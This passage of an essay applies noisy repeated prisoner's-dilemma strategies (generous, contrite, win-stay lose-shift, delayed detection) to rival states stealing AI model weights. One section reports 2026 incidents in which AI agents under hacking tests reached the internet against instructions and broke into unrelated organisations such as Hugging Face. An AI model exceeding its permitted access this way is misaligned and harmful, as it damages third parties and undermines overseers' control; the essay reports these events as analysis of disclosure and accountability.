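In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly. Generous programs, defined as those that cooperated more than their partners did, were quite effective.

The 2025 rerun of Axelrod's second tournament by Knight and colleagues seems to contradict this. When each intended move had a 1% chance of flipping, the average rate of restraint across all programs fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost first place. The new winner held back in 61% of moves, slightly less than average, and tit-for-tat in 70%. Programs that held back less often than their opponents tended to do better.

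The likely explanation is that the two tournaments had different mixes of opponents. In a simple calculation with the standard payoffs and a 1% rate of misreading in both directions, tit-for-tat averages 2.25 points in long games against another tit-for-tat player. Generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3 averages 2.93 against the same opponent, because its forgiveness ends their feuds. But against a constant violator, tit-for-tat averages 0.99 points and generous tit-for-tat only 0.66. If every opponent is one of these two types, the generous rule scores higher only when more than about a third of them play tit-for-tat. In games of 200 moves the threshold is closer to 40%, because fewer feuds have time to begin.

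Real fields are more varied than this. Extra restraint helps against opponents who respond by returning to restraint. It achieves nothing against a program that keeps punishing regardless, and it gives up an easy gain against a program that tolerates violations. Knight and colleagues accept that the comparison is not entirely fair to the original entrants, since many would probably have added ways to correct errors if they had expected any. Generous tit-for-tat was not among the 63 entries, so the rerun did not test it directly.

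A low average rate of restraint does not show that a program is unforgiving, either. Otto Borufsen's program normally behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it has ways to escape alternating retaliation and mutual violation. Every 25 moves it also checks how often its opponent has held back, and it switches to constant violation if the opponent seems random or hostile. It therefore forgives some opponents and not others, a difference that is lost in a single average. In the noisy rerun it came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

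Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament without noise in which they added the rules from a later competition, including generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.33. Generous tit-for-tat came third with 2.819 points, just ahead of tit-for-tat in fourth with 2.812. They endorse a set of principles from an earlier study, which the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes as a test of 195 published strategies. The principles include being generous when there is noise and adjusting to how cooperative the other players are. The evidence therefore supports generosity towards opponents who reciprocate, but not as a policy towards everyone.

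A government responding to one rival faces a single player rather than a field, but it may be unsure what kind of rival it has. It can then treat the threshold of about a third as a rough probability. If B believes that A either plays tit-for-tat or steals constantly, generous tit-for-tat has the higher expected score when B puts the probability of tit-for-tat above that threshold. B could also review A's record from time to time, as Borufsen's program does. With three-month rounds, however, 25 moves take more than six years, and the record would contain only the thefts that B had noticed.

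### Whether a generous state would carry out its threat

The restraint condition tests whether A would violate, assuming B retaliates as its rule requires. But B may prefer not to retaliate, because A also plays generous tit-for-tat and treats B's retaliation as a new violation.

Suppose b = 3, c = 1, error rates are 1%, and two very patient states each forgive one violation in three. If B retaliates after a theft by A, it gains 1 but raises the chance that A steals in the next round by about 65 percentage points, for an expected loss of 1.96. B would therefore do better not to retaliate. The same holds whenever the two states are in the same position and the restraint condition is comfortably met, because whatever deters A from stealing also deters B from stealing in response. If A expects B never to retaliate, A has no reason to refrain from stealing.

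For a model with no errors and no discounting, Lesigang and colleagues identify every rule based only on the rival's last move that is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither of two players using it could do better by switching to another rule. A rule that always holds back after restraint is an equilibrium at any level of forgiveness up to 1 − c/b, because two players using it never violate and so never have to punish. But if both restraint and violation keep occurring, a rule is an equilibrium only when its probability of holding back is exactly c/b higher after restraint than after a violation.

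Because errors make both choices keep occurring in a noisy game, the result implies that only one level of generosity is an equilibrium, the level at which the two sides of the restraint condition are equal. In the example, B is willing both to hold back and to retaliate only when exactly 66% of violations are forgiven, so 66% is the required level and not just the maximum.

Even at this level, B is willing only in the weak sense that it has nothing to lose, since each state gets the same payoff whatever it does. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, point out that a player who deviates from such a rule neither gains nor loses, so the rule is not evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Mathew note that it can break down in the same two steps as tit-for-tat does when there are no errors, giving way first to players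 who always hold back and then to violators. In Lesigang and colleagues' simulations of a game with three possible actions, rules that leave players indifferent in this way were displaced more often than any other class of equilibrium.

A real government may have reasons to retaliate that the model leaves out, such as anger at home or a wish to deter other states. Within the model, the trouble arises because A treats B's theft as a fresh offence even when A's own theft provoked it.

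## Accepting punishment for one's own mistakes: contrite tit-for-tat

Under *contrite tit-for-tat*, a state that has violated by mistake accepts one punishment without striking back. To use the rule, a state must track who is in the wrong as well as who violated last. Boerlijst and colleagues credit the idea to Robert Sugden, who proposed it in 1986.

### Good and bad standing

Each party has a *standing*, good or bad, and both begin in good standing. A party that holds back is in good standing afterwards. A party that violates goes into bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its rival was in bad standing. In that situation, the violation counts as justified punishment and the punisher stays in good standing. A party using contrite tit-for-tat violates in that situation and holds back in all others.

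Suppose again that A's rogue contractor copies B's weights in round 2, and that A's leaders find out before round 3.

| Round | A | B | Standing afterwards | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds back | holds back | both good | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | violates by mistake | holds back | A bad, B good | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | holds back, accepting punishment | violates, punishing A | both good | 0 | 5 |
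| 4 | holds back | holds back | both good | 3 | 3 |

Each state earns 5 points over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6, so each loses one point because of the mistake. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, each would lose a point every two rounds until another error ended the feud. If players make such mistakes in 1% of their moves, two contrite players hold back about 98% of the time in the long run, compared with 50% for two tit-for-tat players and 97% for two generous tit-for-tat players with g = 1/3.

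Contrition doesn't make a state easier to exploit. If A steals in every round, it stays in bad standing and B punishes it in every round after the first, just as under tit-for-tat.

Contrite tit-for-tat also removes the problem that a generous state would rather not carry out its threat. In round 3, B gets 5 points by punishing and 3 by holding back, and A will return to restraint either way, so B prefers to punish. A also has a reason to accept the punishment. If it holds back in round 3, it gets 0 points and then 3, whereas stealing again gets it 1 point and only postpones the 0 to the next round. With the standard payoffs, accepting is better if δ is above 1/3. Deterring a deliberate theft requires more patience, a δ of at least 2/3, because A compares 5 points followed by 0 with 3 points followed by 3.

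Sugden showed that the rule is evolutionarily stable when players sometimes make the wrong move by mistake. Boerlijst and colleagues tested how easily it spreads by simulating populations that began with constant violators. They introduced random new rules from time to time and gave each move a 0.1% chance of going wrong. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it took over in 79 of 100 runs when the payoff for violating alone was raised to 5.5, and in 71 when it was lowered to 3.5.

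In the other 21 runs at the higher payoff, a harsher related strategy called Remorse won. A party using Remorse holds back only if it is in bad standing or if both sides held back in the previous round. After A's mistake, B punishes in round 3, both violate in round 4, and both hold back again in round 5. Two Remorse players also recover, but the mistake lowers each player's score by three points instead of one.

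### Two injured parties

In those simulations, both players always agreed on who was in bad standing. A perception error breaks that agreement. Suppose A has done nothing, but B's security team mistakes an overnight transfer of weights in round 2 for a theft.

| Round | A | B | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | holds back | holds back | nobody has done wrong | A stole without cause |
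| 3 | holds back | violates | B stole without cause | B punished A fairly |
| 4 | violates | holds back | A punished B fairly | A stole again without cause |
| 5 | holds back | violates | B stole again without cause | B punished A fairly |

From round 3 onwards, the moves are the same as in an ordinary echo, and each state averages 2.5 points a round. Both states are following the contrite rule correctly. Each would accept punishment if it thought it had done wrong, but neither ever thinks so. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that contrite tit-for-tat cannot persist once players make errors of perception. The Remorse strategy does worse, averaging 1.75 points a round after a single misreading.

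If misreadings are the only errors, contrition has no effect. A state that violates only in response to a violation it thinks it saw always considers itself in good standing, so it never has a reason to be contrite. It therefore makes the same moves as a tit-for-tat player, and the earlier formula for long-run restraint, β/(α + β), still applies.

A missed detection does no damage by itself. If A steals by mistake and B fails to notice, A refrains from stealing in the next round to accept punishment. B does not punish A, and both remain in good standing.

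An execution error becomes as harmful as a misreading if the violator doesn't know about it. If A's leaders never learn what the contractor did, they see B's punishment as an unprovoked theft and retaliate. The repair in the first table therefore depends at least as much on A knowing what its own agencies do as on A being willing to accept blame.

Looking further back at the record of moves may not settle the dispute. When two states take turns stealing from each other, only the one that stole first is in bad standing. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that a memory of fixed length cannot always identify that state, because the feud may have started before the record does. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes the same difficulty between rivals with conflicting histories. Each side thinks it is owed an apology and owes none, so neither apologises. Standard models of cooperation do not capture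 this problem because they usually assume that both players know the same history.

### When contrition does better than generosity

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared contrition with two other remedies for noise, generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov. Under Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, a player changes its move after a bad result. The noise was random errors in carrying out a choice, the kind that contrition can repair. They used tournaments, theoretical analysis and an ecological simulation, in which the more successful rules become more common.

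Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it quickly restored cooperation without risking exploitation. Pavlov was not robust.

A likely reason the ranking depends on the opponents is that contrition corrects only a player's own errors. Suppose a contrite player faces an ordinary tit-for-tat player. If the contrite player slips, it accepts the punishment and the feud ends. If the tit-for-tat player slips, the contrite player punishes it, the tit-for-tat player retaliates, and the two keep punishing each other in turn. A generous player can end a feud whoever started it, which is valuable against opponents who never correct themselves. That forgiveness is less useful against opponents who do, and it still leaves the generous player worse off whenever a rival violates on purpose.

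Contrition therefore works best between two states if both adopt it. A state that is contrite alone ends only the feuds it knows it began. It could add some generosity to deal with the rest, but the ceiling on generosity would then apply.

### Whether words can replace punishment

When A apologizes by accepting punishment, the two states lose two points between them, and the punishment requires a second theft, which neither state may want. If A could tell B that the contractor had acted without orders, and B let the theft pass, they would lose only one point. But B would be worse off. Over rounds 2 and 3 it would get 3 points and A would get 8, whereas punishment gives each of them 5.

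In an experiment reported in *It's the Thought That Counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), people played a repeated game in which moves sometimes went wrong but partners could see what each player had intended. People cooperated more than in games where they saw only the outcome, and about as much as in games without errors. Most of them responded to the intention alone.

But the experimenters guaranteed that the displayed intentions were real. A government can only state its intentions, and one that stole on purpose would also call the theft an accident. If B accepted every apology, A could steal each quarter and apologise each time, and B would deter theft no better than if its generosity were 1. Accepting only some apologies doesn't solve the problem, because each theft that B excuses counts towards the limit on unpunished thefts, along with those it misses or forgives.

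An apology is therefore more credible if it comes with something a deliberate thief would not want to give. The German soldier who blamed the Prussian artillery had a long record of restraint, and had to stand up on a parapet to apologize. Payment would also make an apology more credible. If A gives up at least as much as it gained from the theft, it has nothing to gain from a false apology, and B doesn't have to steal in return.

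### AI agents that broke into other organisations

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed intrusions that were close to pure execution errors. Both companies had been testing how well their models could hack, running them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little or no human direction. The test environments were supposed to have no access to the open internet, but in each case agents reached it and broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the test.

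The first known victim was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. At that point the company knew that AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not whose agents they were or which model they used, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement as it would any other attack.

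OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. A security alert on 19 July led it to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found the connection and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility the next day. Hugging Face thus learned of the connection one day after the alert, but nine days after the break-in began.

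OpenAI could have known earlier, because an internal team had seen an agent obtain forbidden internet access in late May, as the company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July had not grasped how serious the agents' behaviour was. A government could be in the same position, with one office holding evidence of a violation while another sincerely denies it.

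Anthropic's case took longer to come to light. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review the company began on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. The review covered 141,006 test runs, and within a day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the test environments had internet access even though the instructions to the models ruled it out. Anthropic sent notifications to the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

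Disclosing an intrusion is a stronger signal of good faith when the victim has noticed nothing than when it is already investigating. A deliberate intruder would have kept quiet, and Anthropic could probably have done so for some time. OpenAI might have been identified anyway, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

Both companies also did more than apologise. OpenAI withdrew the research model that was mainly responsible, and in late August its largest planned training run of the kind that had contributed to the behaviour was still on hold. The delay was not purely a penalty it accepted, because OpenAI was also preparing a more capable model and so had its own reasons to wait. OpenAI had two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to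 its records and lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators.

Outside scrutiny was useful partly because the first confessions were incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes later admissions by both companies that the incidents had gone further than they first reported. Neither company was necessarily hiding anything, since both had published within days of finding out. But when an honest early account later proves incomplete, a suspicious victim could easily conclude that it was dishonest.

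Hugging Face did not retaliate. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. However, they already had a business relationship and no history of hostility that would make a claim of accident look like an excuse.

The European Commission has been harder to satisfy. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the Commission's AI Office judged insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that as of 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, though its spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, but the companies may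 avoid them because the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers these tests.

### What a contrite state would have to do

Suppose that an agent under test at one of A's laboratories breaks into a laboratory in B and copies its model weights. B's investigators see a skilled intrusion that leads back to A, but their logs may not show that nobody ordered it. Even with its systems full of the agents' traces, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were.

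A would first have to discover the act on its own, before B replies, by watching its companies and agencies closely enough to catch what they do by accident. OpenAI took more than a week to do this, and Anthropic took around three months, which is a full round in the game between A and B.

A would then have to tell B what happened and provide records that B or a trusted outsider could check. This is harder for a state than for a company, because the same records would show B what A's systems can do. A would also have to make up for the loss. A promise to delete the stolen weights would not be enough, since B cannot verify that no copy remains. If B punished A anyway, A's leaders would have to accept the punishment in front of a public that may know nothing about the original theft.

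The penalty for confessing, k, has to fall within a certain range. Suppose that B punishes every theft it detects but imposes only k for a theft that A reports first. If k is less than c, A can gain by stealing on purpose and confessing. If k is more than (1 − β)b, the punishment A can expect if it says nothing, A does better to keep an accident secret. If we ignore false alarms and discounting and set b = 3 and c = 1, k must lie between 1 and 2.1 when B misses 30% of thefts, and between 1 and 1.2 when B misses 60%. When B misses 70%, the upper limit is 0.9, which is below c, so no penalty works.

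Heavy penalties for a state that admits a mistake can therefore discourage confession, particularly when the victim would probably not have found out otherwise. B may find it hard to keep the penalty light, because its public will want a severe response to what looks like an attack, and A has to decide whether to confess before it knows what B will demand.

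## Changing course after a bad result: win-stay, lose-shift

Contrite tit-for-tat breaks down when two states disagree about which of them is in the wrong. *Win-stay, lose-shift*, the rule that Wu and Axelrod tested under the name Pavlov, does not require them to agree. A state using it starts with restraint, repeats its last choice if the round went well, and switches if the round went badly. A round goes well if the state receives T or R, which means the rival held back, and badly if it receives P or S, which means the rival violated. The state therefore holds back after any round in which both sides made the same choice and violates after any round in which their choices differed.

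### Recovery from a slip and from a misreading

The table shows two cases, each with an error in round 2. In the first, A violates by mistake. In the second, nobody violates, but B's security team mistakes an overnight transfer of weights for a theft.

| Round | A slips: A's move | A slips: B's move | B misreads: A's move | B misreads: B's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | violates by mistake | holds back | holds back | holds back, but sees a theft |
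| 3 | violates | violates | holds back | violates |
| 4 | holds back | holds back | violates | violates |
| 5 | holds back | holds back | holds back | holds back |

A earns 5 points from its slip and repeats the choice, while B earns nothing and switches. Both then get 1 point, a bad result, so both switch back to restraint. Recovering from the misreading takes one round longer because no violation happens until B retaliates in round 3. Both errors lead to one round of mutual violation and then restraint.

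The rule also works when A's leaders never discover a theft by A, whereas under contrite tit-for-tat their ignorance starts a feud. The leaders believe A held back in round 2, so A holds back in round 3 while B retaliates. The moves then match the right-hand side of the table.

If each side slips in 1% of its moves, or misreads 1% of the other's, two states using win-stay, lose-shift hold back about 97% of the time. Two generous or contrite players achieve a similar rate after slips, but under win-stay, lose-shift the victim bears the whole loss before restraint resumes. Over rounds 2 and 3, A collects 6 points, the same as restraint would have earned it, while B, the victim, collects 1. Under contrite tit-for-tat, each would have lost one point.

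### When a deliberate violation pays

A rival that gives up nothing by slipping may be tempted to slip on purpose. Suppose both states have been holding back and A considers one deliberate violation. It would gain T − R at once. In the next round both would violate, so A would get P instead of R, a loss that A values at δ(R − P) today. From the round after that, restraint resumes. A has no reason to violate as long as

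T − R ≤ δ(R − P).

The condition stays the same if A repeats the trick, because A faces the same choice after each round of mutual violation. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) gives the strict form of this inequality.

With the standard payoffs, T − R and R − P are both 2, so the condition holds only at δ = 1, when A cares about the next round as much as this one. At δ = 0.9, violating and then being punished earns A 5.9 points, while two rounds of restraint earn 5.7. Contrite tit-for-tat needs a δ of only two thirds with the same payoffs because its punishment is harsher. The offender gets S instead of P, since it has to hold back while the victim violates.

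In the simpler version of the game, the condition becomes c ≤ δ(b − c), or b/c ≥ 1 + 1/δ, so the victim's loss must be more than twice the violator's gain, however patient the two sides are. With b = 3 and c = 1, any δ of at least 1/2 is enough. For stolen weights, it is uncertain whether b exceeds c at all, and a state relying on this rule would need b to be more than twice c.

When the condition does hold, the threat to retaliate is credible, unlike a generous state's threat. B knows that A will violate again because A has just won. If B retaliates, it gets 1 point and then both return to restraint. If B holds back, it gets nothing and A keeps violating.

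The strategy has a more obvious weakness against a rival that violates in every round. B holds back and gets 0, switches to violation and gets 1, then returns to restraint because 1 is also a bad result. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so B averages 0.5 points a round and its rival averages 3, as much as the rival would get from unbroken mutual restraint. Against tit-for-tat, the same rival would average barely more than 1.

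### How the rule fares in evolving populations

The rule's reputation comes largely from computer simulations. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, each rule responded only to the rival's last move, and generous tit-for-tat won. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, ran longer simulations with a mixed population of probabilistic rules. New rules appeared by mutation, and successful ones spread. To their surprise, win-stay, lose-shift did better than tit-for-tat.

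Their two reasons were that the rule corrects occasional mistakes and that it exploits players who always hold back. If a player using the rule violates by mistake against such an opponent, the player earns 5 points, repeats the choice and keeps earning 5 until another mistake. This behaviour is unattractive, but it protects the population because players who always hold back do badly and stay rare. Among tit-for-tat players, they can become a way for constant violators to spread.

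In *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, Kraines and Kraines (1993) studied a family of win-stay, lose-shift rules modelled on how animals learn from reward and punishment. A player holds back with some probability, and becomes somewhat more likely to repeat its last choice after a good result and somewhat less likely after a bad one. They found that these players reach mutual restraint with a wide variety of opponents, including copies of themselves, and that noise disrupts it little. They also described these players as unforgiving, because they exploit an altruist until they are punished by mutual violation.

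Win-stay, lose-shift is the fastest learner in the Pavlov family because a single bad result reverses its choice completely, but this speed can be a handicap. In *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise*, Kraines and Kraines (1995) studied populations made up only of Pavlov-type players. They found that players who learned much faster than the rest tended to overreact and could not spread, and that win-stay, lose-shift often did poorly under noise. The family's good results in 1993 are therefore weaker evidence for win-stay, lose-shift than they may seem.

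Payoffs matter as much as learning speed. The blog post *The Pavlov Strategy* describes experiments with an online simulator in which tit-for-tat had to start well ahead in numbers to beat win-stay, lose-shift. The simulator used T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Compared with mutual restraint, a violator therefore gains 1 point and then loses 2 in the round of mutual violation that follows, which comfortably meets the stability condition. Tit-for-tat could win there too, but only when constant violators made up a large majority.

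More recently, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) considered every rule that depends on both players' last moves. It describes each of these *memory-one* rules by four probabilities of holding back, one for each possible outcome. Win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1) and tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), with the outcomes in the order R, S, T, P. Players met at random. Most then compared scores with another player and tended to copy the better rule, while a few adopted a new rule at random. To represent noise, Nowak kept every probability between 0.0001 and 0.9999, so no player was perfectly reliable.

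Populations of 100 with rare mutation stayed at low payoffs in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 1,000 with a 1% mutation rate reached the maximum payoff in every version tested. In the simpler game, these larger populations kept restraint high even when c was 99.7% of b.

Win-stay, lose-shift cannot explain that last result, because it is unstable once c is more than half of b. Nowak also ran the simulations with only the 16 rules whose probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, which include both win-stay, lose-shift and tit-for-tat. Those populations did not reach the maximum in the prisoner's dilemma. Successful reciprocity among memory-one players seems to require rules that cooperate with intermediate probability after some outcomes, as generous tit-for-tat does.

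The noise in most of these simulations was also very low. When Nowak raised the minimum error rate from 0.01% to about 1%, populations lost efficiency in some games, especially in the prisoner's dilemma. Two win-stay, lose-shift players still hold back 97% of the time at that error rate, so the loss probably comes from competition between rules rather than slow recovery. The results barely changed when each game had a 0.1% chance of ending after every round, but such games last 1,000 rounds on average, which is 250 years if each round takes three months.

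### Moving in turn

All of these results assume that both sides choose at the same moment, but two governments need not do so. B may discover a theft and respond before A plans its next operation, which makes the game closer to one where the players take turns.

*Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) shows that two win-stay, lose-shift players who move alternately do not recover from a mistake. Suppose A violates by mistake. B, who had held back, violates in reply. Both have now violated, so A switches to restraint. B's violation has met with restraint, so B repeats it, and A switches back to violation. Both latest moves are now violations, so B switches to restraint. A's violation has met with restraint, so A repeats it, and the cycle starts again. This six-move cycle repeats until another error interrupts it, and each player holds back on only one of its three moves.

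Tit-for-tat does even worse in this setting, because one mistake leaves both players violating at every turn. Under *firm but fair*, a player violates only after holding back and suffering a violation. This rule recovers quickly from a mistake when moves alternate, but when moves are simultaneous, the players end up taking turns violating. A state would therefore need to know whether moves are alternating or simultaneous before choosing a rule.

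Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, find that win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable when players move simultaneously, errors are rare and the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost. When players alternate moves and make errors, every cooperative memory-one equilibrium requires them to return to restraint after mutual violation with a precisely calculated probability, and none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, also find that moving in sequence generally reduces cooperation, except when the players' behaviour changes their shared environment in ways that offset the effect.

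### Knowing how the last round paid

Win-stay, lose-shift also depends on each player knowing its own payoff, and in the simulations players always do. The programs that Bertrand and colleagues studied receive an exact score after every round. They learn the rule from these scores alone, by keeping running estimates of each choice's payoff.

People cooperate less when their payoffs are noisy, even if they can see every move. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* (Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 2006), 198 people played 20 ten-round games, each with a new partner. Some received a fixed sum for each outcome, such as 10.5 cents for mutual cooperation. Others received a lottery ticket with the same average value, here a 10.5% chance of a dollar. With fixed payments, cooperation in the opening round rose from 61% in the first game to 93% in the last. With lotteries, it went from 40% to 48%, not a significant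 change.

After a round of mutual cooperation, players who won their lottery cooperated again 83% of the time and those who lost it 68%, although the draw gave no information about the partner. A third group received fixed payments and also saw the results of irrelevant lotteries. They learned to cooperate as well as the first group, so the lottery payoffs, not the extra information, reduced cooperation. A government could make a similar mistake by concluding that restraint was not working when its lead in AI had shrunk for ordinary reasons, such as a good idea at a rival laboratory.

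When weights are stolen, the more serious problem is that the victim government may not notice. If it doesn't, it believes that it received R and continues as before. The thief knows that it succeeded, counts the round as a win and steals again.

Suppose B answers a false alarm by stealing from A, and A does not notice. Under tit-for-tat, B would see that A held back and stop, but under win-stay, lose-shift, B keeps stealing. If each side misses 60% of thefts, B steals 2.5 times on average before A notices and starts stealing too. The two then return to restraint together only if each notices the other's theft in the same round, which has a 16% chance. Ignoring further false alarms, the average time from B's first theft to the next round of mutual restraint is about 16 rounds, or four years. With perfect detection, it is two rounds.

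The next table compares the long-run share of restraint under the two rules, again assuming that both states have the same error rates and steal only when their rule requires it.

| False alarms (α) | Missed detections (β) | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 97% |
| 1% | 30% | 97% | 94% |
| 1% | 60% | 98% | 84% |

Win-stay, lose-shift and tit-for-tat do equally well when each side misses about 20% of thefts. Below that rate, win-stay, lose-shift does better because it ends feuds that tit-for-tat prolongs. Above it, missed detections end most tit-for-tat feuds anyway, but under win-stay, lose-shift they encourage the thief to keep stealing.

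However, poor detection does not make deliberate theft more attractive to a very patient rival. If A steals once, it gains c, and B notices with probability 1 − β. B then steals until it notices that A is stealing too, which takes 1/(1 − β) rounds on average, and A loses b − c in each of those rounds. When β is higher, B is less likely to retaliate but does so for longer, so A's expected loss is b − c whatever the value of β. That loss exceeds the gain from stealing if b is more than twice c. But this is a poor way to restore restraint, because A can stop B only by stealing from B and being caught.

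Late discovery causes a different problem. Suppose B learns this quarter that A stole from it a year ago. B now has a bad result for a choice it made four quarters ago, and it has made other choices since. If B has been restrained throughout, switching to violation at least resembles a delayed punishment. But if B has since begun stealing for some other reason, switching means returning to restraint, so B treats A better because of A's old theft. Tit-for-tat avoids this ambiguity because a state using it answers a violation with a violation, whatever its own last choice was.

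Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore suited to slips and false alarms between states that move at about the same time, learn quickly how each round went, and lose more than twice as much from a theft as the thief gains. It is a poor choice against a rival that may steal constantly, or where thefts often go unnoticed or are discovered a year late. Intelligence services that steal model weights try to stay hidden, so a state using the rule would mostly react to the thefts its rival failed to conceal.

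## Violations noticed late or never

A state that expects retaliation next year has more reason to steal than one that expects it next month, even if the retaliation is certain in both cases. It can steal for longer before it is punished, and it cares less about a punishment that is further away.

### What a year's delay does to deterrence

Suppose that B uses grim trigger, under which it answers a violation by violating forever, and that nobody makes errors. If A starts stealing, B can't respond for L extra rounds. A therefore gets T for L + 1 rounds and P in every round after that, whereas steady restraint would have earned it R throughout. A has no reason to start as long as its gain in the first L + 1 rounds is no larger than its loss in all the later ones:

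(T − R)(1 − δ^(L+1)) ≤ (R − P)δ^(L+1).

This simplifies to

δ^(L+1) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The table assumes that each round lasts a month.

| Lag (L) | Time from theft to response | Lowest δ per month | The same patience per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 4 months | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 7 months | 0.91 | 0.30 |
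| 12 | 13 months | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 24 | 25 months | 0.97 | 0.72 |

A monthly δ of 0.95 means that A values a point next year at a little over half a point now. Many governments are probably that patient. But δ also reflects the chance that the relationship lasts. If A's leaders think there is an even chance that one side will win the AI race within a year, after which no reprisal would matter, their yearly δ is at most 0.5. A threat that takes 13 months to carry out would then not deter them.

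To make up for a longer delay, B would have to punish much more heavily. If δ is just high enough to sustain restraint with a 13-month delay, P has to fall from 1 to −3 when the delay doubles to 26 months.

The restraint condition for generous tit-for-tat changes in the same way. B's reply to A's theft now comes L + 1 rounds later instead of one, so δ becomes δ^(L+1):

δ^(L+1)(1 − g)(1 − α − β) ≥ c/b.

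Suppose b = 3, c = 1, the monthly δ is 0.95 and B has a 1% false-alarm rate. If B misses 30% of thefts and can respond the next month, it can forgive up to 49% of the thefts it sees and still deter A. With a 12-month lag, it can forgive only 6%. If B misses 60% of thefts, it can forgive up to 10% when it can respond the next month, but with a 12-month lag even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter A.

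A theft that B never discovers is equivalent to one with an infinite lag, so the same scale can measure late and missed detections. Deterrence depends on the average of δ^(L+1) over all the lags A might face, counting an undiscovered theft as zero. With a monthly δ of 0.95, if B discovers every theft but answers it 13 months later, the average is 0.51. If B answers 60% of thefts within a month and never discovers the rest, the average is 0.57. A security team that catches some thefts quickly can therefore deter A more than one that eventually catches them all.

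Help from a third state can also limit the damage. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) gives an example with three players who stop cooperating for good once they see a violation. If all three see every move at once, cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/3. If two of them see each other's moves one round late, while the third sees everything immediately, the minimum rises to 0.414. It never rises above 1/2, however slowly the first two observe each other, because the third player starts punishing immediately. An ally of B with better intelligence could do the same, if it were willing to punish A for stealing from B.

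### Slower feuds

When two tit-for-tat players respond late, each feud has the same average number of violations but lasts longer. Suppose rounds last three months and L is 3, so that each state answers a theft a year after it happens. A's rogue contractor copies B's weights in the spring. B retaliates the following spring, A retaliates the spring after that, and so on. In the other three quarters of each year both states hold back, because each is responding to a quarter in which the other did nothing.

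With no lag, play consists of two independent chains of replies. With a lag of L there are 2(L + 1) chains, or eight in this example. With or without a lag, a violation in each chain goes unanswered with probability β and a peaceful move provokes a violation with probability α, so the long-run share of restraint remains β/(α + β).

If each side misses 30% of thefts, a false alarm leads to 3.3 violations on average. The last comes about seven months after the first if there is no lag, and more than two years after it if the response time is one year. With the same one-year response time, if each side misses only 1% of thefts, the average feud lasts about a century.

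Lag weakens the threat that prevents deliberate theft, but it also makes restraint break down more slowly after accidents. Two tit-for-tat players who start in restraint and make errors in 1% of their moves average 2.46 points over 200 rounds without a lag and 2.77 when L is 3.

This calculation assumes that each state knows which theft it is answering, which is harder after a year's delay. By the time B steals in retaliation, A has held back for three quarters, and A's leaders may never have heard of the contractor. They could easily mistake B's retaliation for a new attack.

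### Waiting until both sides have seen the evidence

In practice, lags also vary. B might discover one theft in a week and another after ten months, and A can't know which thefts B has discovered. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) show how players can still cooperate by deliberately waiting before they respond.

In their model, each piece of evidence is dated but arrives after a random delay, and only the player who receives it knows when it arrived. Their example is two distant friends who send each other gifts by post, where the postmark shows when each gift was sent. For stolen weights, the equivalent would be a forensic report that establishes both that the theft happened and when.

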